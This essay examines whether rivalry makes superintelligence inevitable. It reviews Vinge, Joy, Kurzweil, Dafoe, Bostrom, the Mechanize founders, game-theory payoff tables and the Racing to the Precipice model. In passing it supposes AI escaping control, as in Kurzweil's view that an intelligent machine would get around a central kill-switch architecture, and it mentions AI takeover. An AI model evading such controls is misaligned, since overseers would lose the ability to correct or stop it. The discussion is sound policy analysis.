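# Whether competition makes advanced AI inevitable

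## What the competition argument claims

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Many people expect rivalry to drive somebody to build it, whatever the rest of the world decides. The competition argument is that AI brings wealth and military power, so a state or firm that gives it up will lose ground to those that carry on, and they will build superintelligence. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made a version of this argument in 1993. Politicians and the heads of frontier companies (the firms that train the most capable AI models of their time) now use parts of it to explain why they cannot slow down. People often add that computers keep getting faster and that faster computers lead to more capable AI.

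### The chain of premises

Laid out in order, the argument has five premises and a conclusion.

1. Advanced AI gives whoever has it a large economic or military advantage.
2. Several actors, whether states or firms, can build it.
3. An actor that abstains falls behind and cannot stop the others.
4. Computing hardware keeps getting cheaper and faster.
5. More processing yields more general capability.

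Therefore someone builds superintelligence.

The premises about rivalry explain why people would try to build advanced AI, and the premises about hardware explain how they could succeed. The argument needs both, because rivalry alone doesn't make a technology possible. Two kingdoms that feared each other could race to build a perpetual-motion machine for a hundred years and still fail, because such a machine can't be built.

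Competition forces countries to adopt a technology only if it gives its users a large advantage. AI is clearly useful, but people disagree about how large an advantage it gives. People who want their country to race usually assume that the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI at least as good as the best humans in every cognitive field) would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt this in *Against racing to AGI*, because the size of the lead may matter more than the level reached. An AI at capability level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15 but not rivals at level 29. If so, a state can trail the leader by a step or two and keep its independence. Trailing may also be cheap, since spies can steal a finished model and competitors can train their own systems on its answers.

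If only one actor could build superintelligence, whether it gets built would depend on that actor's choice. The number of actors who could build it depends on how hard it is to make. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a nuclear bomb that needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Any inventive science student would soon be able to work out how to make one, and Bostrom concluded that no government could keep the method secret for long. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and Bostrom counted only nine states with nuclear weapons. Frontier AI is like the real bomb as long as it needs vast amounts of compute (the total calculation used to train or run a system), and it becomes more like the imaginary one as compute gets cheaper.

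The premise about falling behind also assumes that the abstainer cannot stop the others. That is certainly true of a small firm, but perhaps not of a powerful state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a state that sees a rival close to domination to consider sabotage or missile strikes on data centres, and they think either would halt the work at a site almost at once. A world in which states bomb each other's data centres would be frightening, but superintelligence would not be certain in it.

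If chips stopped improving tomorrow, developers would keep competing and might still build advanced AI, but nobody could say when. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, discussed this in a February 2025 interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He noted that some of the central ideas behind neural networks existed long before they had much effect, apparently because compute was still too expensive. Once compute is cheap, any doctoral student can experiment, and somebody is likely to find the missing idea. Without better chips, developers would have to rely on larger budgets and on algorithmic progress, meaning methods that give the same result with less compute.

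The competition argument also needs a separate claim, that more processing gives machines new abilities. A pocket calculator that runs a billion times faster still only does arithmetic. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) use the calculator as an example of older automation, which took over one narrow task and left people to decide when the answer was useful. They expect AI to take over that judgement too. If they were wrong, and extra processing only made machines faster at things they already did, competition would produce very fast narrow machines but not advanced AI.

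### Four meanings of "inevitable"

When people call superintelligence inevitable they may mean any of these:

- it is certain to happen at some time;
- it is certain to happen soon;
- no single actor can prevent it;
- all actors together cannot prevent it.

Whether an event is inevitable depends on the period in question. A major earthquake on an active fault is certain to happen eventually but may be unlikely this year. Inevitability depends just as much on whether one actor or all actors together could prevent the event. One depositor cannot stop a run on a shaky bank by leaving her savings there, but the depositors can stop it if they all leave their money where it is.

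Rivalry supports only the claim about single actors. Yet it is easy to slide from there to the claim about everyone. Imagine three frontier companies. The head of the first points out, truthfully, that if her company stops, the other two will carry on. The heads of the other two can each make the same point, also truthfully. A listener hears all three and concludes that nothing can stop the technology. But each of the three statements took it for granted that the other two companies would continue, and that is exactly what would be false if all three stopped together. (The word "we" helps the slide along. "We can't stop this" is about one company when a chief executive says it in a board meeting, and sounds like a fact about humanity when a newspaper prints it.)

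To extend from one actor to all actors, the argument must also assume that the actors cannot coordinate. Bostrom makes a similar claim, that the present world order has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where vital national security interests are involved. This is a serious obstacle to a joint halt, but it does not show that one is impossible, because Bostrom holds that much stronger global governance could change the situation, though it would require extensive surveillance. The same article's remark that "We can invent but we cannot un-invent" gives the assumption even less support, because it applies to things people have already invented.

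Kulveit and colleagues discuss the spread of AI through the economy and government rather than the building of superintelligence. They argue that people who resist the pressure to hand work over to AI will eventually lose out to people who do not. They ask separately whether humanity could notice this and coordinate against it. They answer "Not necessarily", for a separate reason, which is that companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on influencing the states and the public opinion that might restrain them.

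A pessimist can still grant that everyone together could stop developing advanced AI but bet that they won't, since people are sometimes certain not to do things they could do. That is a forecast about politics, so it needs political evidence. Facts about what happens to one party that stops alone do not settle it.

### Technological determinism and Dafoe's version of it

The idea that technology shapes society more than society shapes it is much older than the debate about AI. Scholars call it technological determinism. In the decades after 1960, some of them wrote as though technology had a will. Langdon Winner described it as autonomous, and Jacques Ellul described people as under pressure to choose whatever worked best. A later school, the social constructivists, studied how particular inventions came about and found dead ends, competing ideas of what a bicycle or an aeroplane should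 be, and people making decisions. By the time Dafoe was a doctoral student, according to the interview with 80,000 Hours, "technological determinism" was mostly a term that critics applied to other people's views.

In 2015, Dafoe tried to defend part of technological determinism with a theory he called military–economic adaptationism. He argued that constructivists are right about the small scale but wrong to dismiss large-scale patterns. He compared them to scientists who study how wind and thrown rocks make waves, and who scoff at an observer who has noticed that the water is highest when the Moon is overhead. The pattern is real, even though the observer cannot yet explain the Moon's pull.

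Dafoe suggests that competition pulls history in a particular direction. At the local level, each society is free to adopt or reject a new technology, but some choices bring more wealth or a stronger army. A society that gains these puts pressure on its neighbours, which either copy it or lose resources to it. Over generations, the ways of life that compete well survive, even if nobody wanted the overall direction. Dafoe accepts the old saying against determinism that technology merely opens a door, and adds that "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

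Japan is the main case. Under the Tokugawa regime, in Dafoe's telling, the government gathered everyone who knew how to make firearms into one place and paid them not to, until the country had lost the technology. This lasted for roughly two hundred years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, gave a demonstration of his cannon and promised to come back with more ships. About fifteen years of upheaval followed, and then a deliberate effort to learn everything Western industry could teach. Japan had been able to choose, but outsiders decided how long the choice would last. (The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that the sea had bought much of that time, and that a country on the Asian steppe would have had far less freedom.)

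Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, generalised the pattern. When one country adopted policies that stopped growth, others kept developing until they could invade it or force it to reform. Bostrom noted that a world under a single authority would be an exception, because it would have no outside competitor. This history is therefore good evidence that a competitor that abstains alone cannot hold out forever, but it includes no case in which every competitor abstained.

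Japan's case also differs from superintelligence because Perry's steamships already existed. Competition explains well why a technology spreads once somebody has it, but less well why anybody makes it in the first place. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, support Dafoe on why technology spreads, arguing that states adopt it to avoid attack or coercion by other states. But they study adoption, not invention, and start from the observation that states mostly rely on technology from abroad.

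Dafoe answers this kind of worry by saying that societies anticipate competition. Aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing one plane after another, and governments likewise prepare for contests that have not happened yet. This seems right, but it has a drawback, which Dafoe acknowledges. If expected competition drives societies, a critic can equally well say that an ideology of military greatness drives them. Unlike an invading fleet, which is there whatever anyone thinks of it, an expectation can be mistaken, and people can be talked out of it. Dafoe also grants that military competition has declined a great deal in the modern era.

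### The completion conjecture

Some people think superintelligence is certain in the long run for a reason that doesn't involve rivalry. In a longer paper, also called *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed the technological completion conjecture that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The order of research would matter little in the end, because a capability that nobody pursues would still turn up, either by an indirect route or because better instruments and understanding had made the direct route so easy that a tiny effort was enough.

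Bostrom lists two ways in which the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too hard to reach with any amount of work. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though research in general continues. The conjecture also doesn't specify a date. Bostrom asks doubters whether they would still doubt it after 10,000 years, which is a fair question about the long run but doesn't support the claim that superintelligence will arrive soon.

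The conjecture assumes that humanity does not stop development, so it cannot be used to prove that humanity is unable to stop. Bostrom says that a person could accept the conjecture and still expect development to cease before it is complete. He does think a deliberate, permanent halt would be hard, because enough people would have to want it, no country or underground group could be allowed to continue, and the policy would have to last for tens of thousands of years. A thirty-year delay would not have to meet the last of these requirements.

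If superintelligence alone were banned while the rest of science continued, the conjecture's condition would still hold, and the conjecture implies that the ban would eventually fail. But the reasoning behind the conjecture applies much better to neglected technologies than to prohibited ones. A tiny effort is enough when nobody objects, but it may not be enough when inspectors are looking for it. A ban that inspectors kept enforcing would be a case of Bostrom's second exception.

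### Two games that look alike

Writers on AI races often use a table from game theory. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the prisoner's dilemma to explain the view they oppose. Two actors, A and B, each choose to hold back or to race. The first number in each cell is how good the outcome is for A, and the second is how good it is for B.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
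| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same goes for B, so both race and get 2 each, though they would get 3 each if both held back. Trust does not help, because A would race even if it were sure that B would hold back.

If mutual restraint is worth 4 and racing alone is worth 3, instead of the reverse, the game becomes a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt.

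| Trust dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here A prefers to hold back if B holds back and to race if B races, so its choice depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better when *p* is above two thirds. The exact threshold depends on the payoffs, which are only illustrative, but any payoffs in the same order would produce a threshold. A bank run is a game of this type, because nobody gains by running unless others run.

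The two games can look the same from outside, since two frightened rivals may end up racing in either one, but the remedies differ. In a trust dilemma, believable evidence that the other side is holding back is enough, while in a prisoner's dilemma something has to change the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing. Fuller models of AI races add players and uncertainty about who is ahead, and their equilibria depend on those details.

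Which table fits AI depends largely on how dangerous one thinks superintelligence is. Someone who expects the winner to control it and rule the world with it will rank racing alone as the best outcome, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who expects a hasty winner to lose control of it will rank mutual restraint above winning alone, which makes it a trust dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum remark that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory. If a race between two makes extinction likely enough, mutual racing is the worst outcome and the best response to a rival who races is to hold back, so the usual reason for racing, that the other side is doing it, no longer applies.

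Both payoff tables include an outcome in which neither side races. It is hard to tell whether two particular states could reach that outcome and stay there, but a payoff table cannot prove that this is impossible.

### Who asserts it and who denies it

Many prominent statements assert the first premise and add advice. In September 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world", a remark quoted in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum collect later examples. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. The US government's AI Action Plan of 2025 called it "imperative" that America and its allies win the race. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have argued that democracies need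 to get there before authoritarian states. All of these statements are about who should be first, and they take for granted that somebody will be, which is what the competition argument is supposed to prove.

Critics of the argument dispute different parts of it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that they did not believe a race to AGI was yet under way, and that a state's own conduct affects whether its rivals race. *Myth, Power, and Agency*, a forum by scholars of war and technology, describes inevitability in security and defence as a self-fulfilling prophecy, because governments that believe in the race act in ways that create it. This happens in a trust dilemma, where a low enough *p* on both sides produces the race that each side feared. The frontier companies' pledges in 2026 to pace their work also presuppose that some restraint is possible.

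Dafoe's position is somewhere between the camps. Critics of the way people talk about AGI complain that treating it as inevitable denies citizens the chance to imagine alternatives, and the interview with 80,000 Hours presents their complaint fairly. Dafoe replies that people who want to shape history need to know accurately where they can change it, because in some places the system counteracts whatever pressure they apply and their effort is wasted.

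## The first debate: Vinge, Joy and Kurzweil

### Vinge's forecast and his claim about bans

In March 1993, at a symposium that NASA sponsored, Vernor Vinge predicted that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, named this event the Singularity, because he thought that existing ways of predicting the future would stop working there. He saw four routes to it. A computer might become superhumanly intelligent, a large network might "wake up", people might merge closely with their machines, or biologists might improve the human brain. The first three depend on hardware, and hardware had followed "an amazingly steady curve" for decades. That curve was his main evidence. He said he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. (He gave calendar years because Charles Platt had pointed out to him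 that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years.)

A hardware trend gives a date only if one knows how much hardware is enough. Vinge used the human brain as the measure, and reported that experts at a workshop in August 1992 disagreed widely about its computing power. Most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is very nearly Vinge's own window. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believe, in which case the machines of 1992 might be ten billion times too weak.

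If computing power doubles every two years, a factor of a thousand takes about ten doublings, or twenty years, and a factor of ten billion takes about 33 doublings, or 66 years. The two minorities' estimates therefore put brain-level hardware in 2012 or in the late 2050s, depending on how much computation neurons do, which nobody knew. Vinge thought that in the second case the Singularity might never come, because hardware progress would level off first, once engineers could no longer automate the design of better chips. He also expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts, so hardware would have to go well past the brain's power before anyone succeeded.

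His reason for expecting an upheaval after that came from the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought that somebody would more likely than not build the first such machine before 2000, but nobody did. His idea concerns what follows the first machine and gives no reason to think that anyone will build it. But it does raise the stakes of a race, since a small lead could quickly grow into a large one.

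Vinge then asked whether anyone could prevent the Singularity, and answered that if it can happen, it will. He argued that progress would continue even if every government were "in deadly fear of it", because advances in automation bring such a compelling advantage that forbidding them only ensures that "someone else will get them first". He made this competition argument in about two sentences, gave no example of a ban that had failed in this way, and relied on his readers to find the incentives obvious.

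But one of these sentences describes a world in which all governments are afraid, while the other describes a ban that leaves somebody free to continue. If all governments enforced a ban, "someone else" would have to be a government that cheated or a group of outlaws, and Vinge did not explain how either would get the necessary computers. He also assumed that terrified governments would still want to be first. A government that truly fears the technology would probably rather have nobody build it than win, which makes the situation Vinge chose a trust dilemma and the case where competitive pressure is weakest.

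Vinge's argument was more convincing where it referred to "every advance in automation". In 1993 companies were selling programs for algebra and engineering design, not superintelligence, and Vinge mentioned such programs as tools that already spared people drudgery. A government that wanted to stop short of the Singularity would have to pick a point at which to forbid the next useful product, and its citizens would notice the loss of that product long before they saw the danger. Similarly, Vinge thought any safety rules strict enough to control a superhuman machine would also make it less able, so competition would favour the more dangerous models.

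Vinge wrote that people were still free to choose the initial conditions of the Singularity, which he compared to an avalanche that small things can set off. He hoped that tools that amplify human intelligence would give people more options, though he admitted that some of these tools were frightening too.

### Joy's case for relinquishment

Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, thought people could do more than choose the starting conditions. His essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (*Wired*, 2000) dealt with genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms) and robotics. Joy feared these technologies because their products might copy themselves and because small groups might be able to use them with knowledge alone. He proposed what he called relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the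 pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

Joy agreed with much of Vinge's picture. He thought companies were developing the new technologies under "competitive pressures" and that a race, once begun, would be very hard to end. But he thought the pressure still left people a choice. The scientists who built the atomic bomb believed they were in a race with Hitler, while the engineers of 2000 faced no such enemy. Joy thought habit, desire, the economic system and a competitive need to know drove these engineers. People can change these things, at least in principle, and he thought they still had time.

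Joy cited germ weapons as a precedent, because the United States gave them up unilaterally and without preconditions before the 1972 treaty banned them. In Joy's account, the Americans reasoned that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so American research would end up arming terrorists and hostile states. They concluded that the United States would be safer without the weapons, whatever others did.

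This is a counterexample to the idea that a state never gives up a weapon while its rivals remain free to build it. Whether the example applies to AI is less clear. A government finds it easy to give up a weapon that it believes makes it less safe, but the competition argument assumes that advanced AI gives its owner a large advantage. Joy's precedent therefore helps only people who can first persuade governments that building superintelligence endangers the builder, because the builder will lose control of it or because others will steal it.

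Joy gave more thought to verification than Vinge had given to bans. He wrote that it is harder to check that people have given something up when the forbidden activity is harder to tell from legitimate ones. In 1945 this was fairly simple, because nuclear technology divided reasonably well into military and commercial uses and radioactivity is easy to measure. The new technologies are thoroughly commercial, so inspectors would have to look inside private companies and their computer networks on an unprecedented scale, and the companies would resist. Joy suggested new forms of protection for intellectual property, so that firms could admit inspectors without losing their secrets, and a code of ethics under which scientists would report violations even at high personal risk.

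The Register (2000), a technology news site, found the inspection scheme impractical but the idea about intellectual property interesting. A harsher reply, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), accused Joy of ignoring earlier thinking. Joy himself had written that anybody can copy ideas, and that nobody has to mine or refine them like uranium and plutonium. This is a good objection to the inspection scheme, because if knowledge alone were enough to build a dangerous technology, inspectors would have no materials to track.

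### Kurzweil's reply: totalitarian control or narrow limits

The inventor Ray Kurzweil had helped to alert Joy to these dangers and often defended him against people who thought the technologies impossible, but the two men disagreed about the remedy. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that giving up whole fields of technology would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". He extended the argument in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*.

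Kurzweil thinks broad relinquishment is unworkable mainly because there is no single project to stop. He argues that nanotechnology is where miniaturisation leads, and engineers in every industry are making things smaller for their own reasons. The book extends this argument to AI. Better algorithms, better brain scans and cheaper computing each have their own uses, and each small step looks harmless. To prevent their combined result, a government would have to stop most of the steps. Kurzweil concludes that only a worldwide totalitarian system that gave up the idea of progress could do this.

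He doubted that even such a system would succeed. He thought a ban would drive research underground, where only the least responsible people would have the dangerous knowledge, and responsible people would lack the tools to develop defences. He also thought that totalitarian control was becoming harder to establish because cheap communication spreads power. For example, he credited fax machines, photocopiers and personal computers with helping to defeat the Soviet coup of 1991.

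The argument that banned research would go underground works well for a pathogen that somebody could make in a college laboratory, which was one of Joy's fears, but less well for anything that needs a building full of specialised chips and as much electricity as a power station produces. Kurzweil's book assumed that AI would emerge from many scattered efforts. If a few companies with enormous data centres do the decisive work instead, a government can find them without mass surveillance. Enforcing a ban would again require totalitarian control if computing became cheap enough for people to do this work in a basement. Kurzweil expected that to happen, so his argument was consistent with his forecast.

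Kurzweil did accept "fine-grained" relinquishment, meaning narrow bans on particular designs. One was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, an organisation that promotes nanotechnology, against building machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. He also favoured a ban on machines that carry their own instructions for self-copying. Under an alternative called the broadcast architecture, each machine would have to fetch the instructions from a secure central server, whose operators could cut the machine off. In the book he made two exceptions to the Foresight rule, for a future defence system against hostile nanomachines and for probes that explore other solar systems. He also accepted that short, well-defined moratoriums might sometimes be necessary, like the pause of about ten months that biologists observed in the 1970s before they agreed on rules for gene splicing.

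Kurzweil had no comparable safeguard for AI. The broadcast architecture would fail because an intelligent machine would find a way around it. He wrote that no purely technical strategy would control strong AI, and he hoped that machines developed one product at a time in an open market would reflect the values of the society that bought them. His real disagreement with Joy was therefore over how precisely dangerous research could be separated from the rest, and he never tried to draw that line within AI research. He did not consider, for example, a rule that let companies sell and improve existing systems but forbade training runs above a certain size. Such a rule would not require anyone to give up the idea of progress. It would need enforcement in every country with enough chips, which would be very hard, but much easier than policing all of technology.

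### Doubts about whether it can be built

Most of Vinge's early critics attacked his claims about technology and left the one about competition alone. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on the Singularity from scientists and futurists, and added his own. Hanson pointed out that computers had made engineers much more productive over the decades, yet Moore's law had not sped up, because design problems had also become harder. People tend to make the easiest improvements first, so a machine that could redesign itself might find each gain harder than the last, and Good's explosion would die out. Anders Sandberg, another contributor, worried that people who see the Singularity as destiny tend to feel helpless.

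Vinge came to take technical failure seriously as well. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) called the Singularity "not at all a sure thing", although he still thought it the most likely non-catastrophic future. He suggested, half-jokingly, that it might fail because the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware. Each tenfold improvement in hardware would then add the same amount to what software can do. If a machine with a thousand units of power scores 3, one with a million scores 6 and one with a trillion scores 12. Exponential progress in chips would produce only slow, steady progress in what computers can do.

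Vinge (2007) devoted a talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, to this possibility, and imagined elderly nerds in 2040 asking where the Singularity was. In his scenario, large software projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Customers stop paying for faster chips because nobody can make good use of them, so manufacturers slow down and Moore's law ends, even though no physical limit prevents further progress. This is a useful correction to his 1993 argument, which treated hardware progress almost as a natural force, because that progress continues only while somebody finds it worth paying for.

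By 2012 Vinge had also become blunter about his predicted dates. He had based them on Moore's law and estimates of the brain's computing power, and in *Who's Afraid of First Movers?* (Vinge, 2012) he called both numbers "highly dubious". Ignorance about the necessary software made the dates even more uncertain.

In these talks, Vinge retreated from inevitability less than it appears. His 1993 claim already began with "if", and over the years he changed only how much weight he gave that condition. In his September 2005 talk, he still said there were very good arguments that banning research is futile. He also warned that one of the worst ways for the Singularity to arrive would be suddenly, as "the chaotic climax of a military arms race".

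### Mechanize and the evidence from simultaneous invention

The fullest recent statement of inevitability is *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), by the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. They argue that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever anyone chooses now. They apply this to AI that replaces human workers entirely, a somewhat different goal from superintelligence, and conclude that the only real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to develop it.

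Unlike Vinge, Barnett and colleagues offer historical evidence. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers at the patent office for almost identical telephones. Bell's application was fifth in the day's records and Gray's was thirty-ninth. The sociologist Robert K. Merton held that such multiple discoveries are normal in science and that only discoveries made once need explaining. Barnett and colleagues add that civilisations with no contact developed many of the same things. When Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and a standing army.

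These cases show that individual inventors are replaceable. If Hall had never worked on aluminium, the world would have had cheap aluminium at about the same time. Suppose ten teams are working on an invention, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of succeeding this year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. If one team quits for reasons of conscience, the chance falls to 1 − 0.7⁹, or about 96 per cent. An engineer or small company that declines to work on advanced AI can expect to make about that much difference.

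But nobody was trying to stop Hall or Héroult. No law forbade aluminium, no inspectors looked for telephones, and Bell and Gray both hoped for a patent. So the cases cannot show what happens when people try to withhold a technology. A treaty that reached all ten teams would not remove them one at a time. If it cut each team's yearly chance to 1 per cent, the chance that anyone succeeded this year would be slightly under 10 per cent. (Over ten years it would be about 63 per cent, so a leaky ban that stays equally leaky buys time and not much else.)

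Lists of simultaneous inventions also leave out technologies that people thought of but did not build, since an unbuilt machine has no inventors to compare. The lists do show that once the prerequisites exist, several people will soon think of the next step, so it is unwise to rely on keeping an idea secret. But building the technology may require a large factory, a budget and a government permit, and somebody can refuse any of them. Gray's and Bell's lawyers could describe the telephone to the patent office on paper, but a developer must pay for chips before it can build a frontier AI system.

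The essay's own example from AI supports the same conclusion. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. They take this as proof that invention follows quickly when the conditions are in place. If so, whoever controls those conditions, in this case a very large number of chips, has some control over when the invention arrives.

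The evidence from isolated civilisations is better in that it concerns things people built and used, but it has less to do with competition, since the Aztecs and the Spanish were not rivals before 1519. It is also patchier than the essay suggests. The essay lists the wheel among the things that isolated civilisations developed independently. Drago (2025), in *Technocalvinism*, replies that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable draught animals. Drago finds this unconvincing, because people could have pushed carts and wheelbarrows. Whether or not those historians are right, the Aztecs had small working wheels and did not build wagons.

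The Mechanize founders give a separate list of examples to support their claim that bans fail. Catholic monarchies failed to contain the printing press, Britain failed to keep its industrial machinery from reaching other countries in the early nineteenth century, and the United States failed to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s. Many countries built nuclear weapons despite international efforts to limit them. These examples are more relevant than the telephone, but in the first three the technology already existed and the authorities were trying to stop it from spreading. The British and American controls were also the policies of single countries. Jan Kulveit, the first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, wrote a reply to the essay, and commenters on it gave counterexamples. China kept silk-making from spreading westward for centuries, although foreigners had strong incentives to learn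 it, and the world has fewer nuclear weapons now than at the peak of the Cold War.

Barnett and colleagues concede one counterexample themselves. Human cloning has been feasible for about a generation, and nobody has developed it. They explain that a clone takes decades to grow up and give anyone an advantage, so cloning says little about technologies that pay off at once. This is reasonable, and it also changes the argument. The claim is no longer that technologies appear when their time comes, only that those with quick and overwhelming advantages do. Drago objects that this makes the theory impossible to refute, because its defenders can say of any technology that people gave up that its advantage can't have been decisive. The objection would lose its force if the founders said in advance which advantages count as decisive. (A month later they turned the same charge on their own critics,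 in an essay called *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*.)

The essay ends with a job advertisement: "Want to help accelerate the inevitable? We're hiring software engineers." Drago thinks the advertisement explains the theory, because skilled AI researchers are scarce and are easier to recruit if they believe refusing would change nothing. Drago is also a startup founder, but wants companies to build AI that helps workers instead of replacing them. Kulveit likewise suspects that people who have staked their careers on automation will work hard not to see a choice. One commenter disagreed, because the founders seem to have held similar views well before they started the company. A financial interest is a reason to check the evidence carefully, but it doesn't make the evidence wrong. The advertisement's wording is more revealing than the motive, because if engineers can accelerate the inevitable,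 they can affect when it happens.

The founders accept that delay may be possible, and several of their critics care more about delay than prevention. One commenter on Kulveit's post wrote that a car will stop whether the driver brakes gently or hits a wall, but the passengers care which happens. Another thought that postponing superintelligence by even one generation could be very useful, because people might learn how to build it properly in the meantime. Matthew Barnett, one of the three founders, answered in the same discussion that a pause would not do much to prevent a violent takeover by AI, and that faster progress could save billions of lives through medicine. This argument about the benefits and harms of delay only matters if people can bring a delay about.

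## What mathematical models of an AI race show

Rivals will delay superintelligence together only if each expects to do better by slowing down than by continuing. Researchers have built several mathematical models of AI races. The oldest assumes a race and predicts how much risk the racers will take. Newer models allow each side to slow down and identify the conditions under which it would.

### Racing to the Precipice

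*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works with probability *s*, the winner's safety level, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

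The range μ sets how much capability matters compared with recklessness. If μ is 10, a team that drops all its precautions gains one point in a contest where teams' capabilities often differ by three or four points. If μ is 0.1, the outcome depends almost entirely on recklessness.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if the winner's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Teams with an enmity of 0 don't care who wins, and teams with an enmity of 1 think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

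In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. The teams are all in the same position, so in equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice, they all choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*.

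To find that *s*, imagine that one team trims its safety by a small amount ε, which adds ε to its score. This changes the result only if the best rival was ahead by less than ε, and the chance of that is about ε/μ, however many teams there are. In those cases the team swaps a rival's AI, worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it on average, for its own, worth *s*, and so gains *se*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases its AI is now more likely to fail by ε. The choice is in balance when the gain equals the loss:

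ε*se*/μ = ε/*n*, and therefore *s* = μ/(*ne*).

If μ is at least *ne*, the teams choose total safety, since *s* cannot exceed 1. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(*ne*).

Suppose two teams with μ = 1 and *e* = 1 both start at total safety. If one cuts its safety to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point, which adds 0.01 to its expected payoff. The extra risk of disaster subtracts only 0.005, because it matters only in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. Both teams therefore keep cutting until safety falls to 0.5, where a win is worth half as much and further cuts bring no gain. The risk of disaster is then 50 per cent, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had stayed at total safety.

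With five teams, safety falls to 0.2 and the risk of disaster rises to 80 per cent. Recklessness still buys the same increase in the chance of winning, but each team now wins only a fifth of the time, so it bears less of the cost of its own carelessness. The formula gives these risks of disaster for other values:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 80% |
| μ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
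| μ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 60% |

Halving enmity has the same effect as doubling the importance of capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought people could do more about enmity, for instance by sharing discoveries or merging projects.

The model's most surprising result is that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. With two teams again, μ = 2 and *e* = 1, both teams choose total safety if neither knows its own or its rival's capability. If each team knows only its own capability, the risk of disaster is 33 per cent, because a team that knows it is weak takes large risks to make up for it. If both capabilities are public, the risk rises to 42 per cent. The runner-up can then see exactly how much safety it would have to give up to win, so the leader cuts its own safety until that is no longer worthwhile for the runner-up. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*. With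 *e* = 1, a leader who is ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster, while a leader who is ahead by 1 or more takes no risk.

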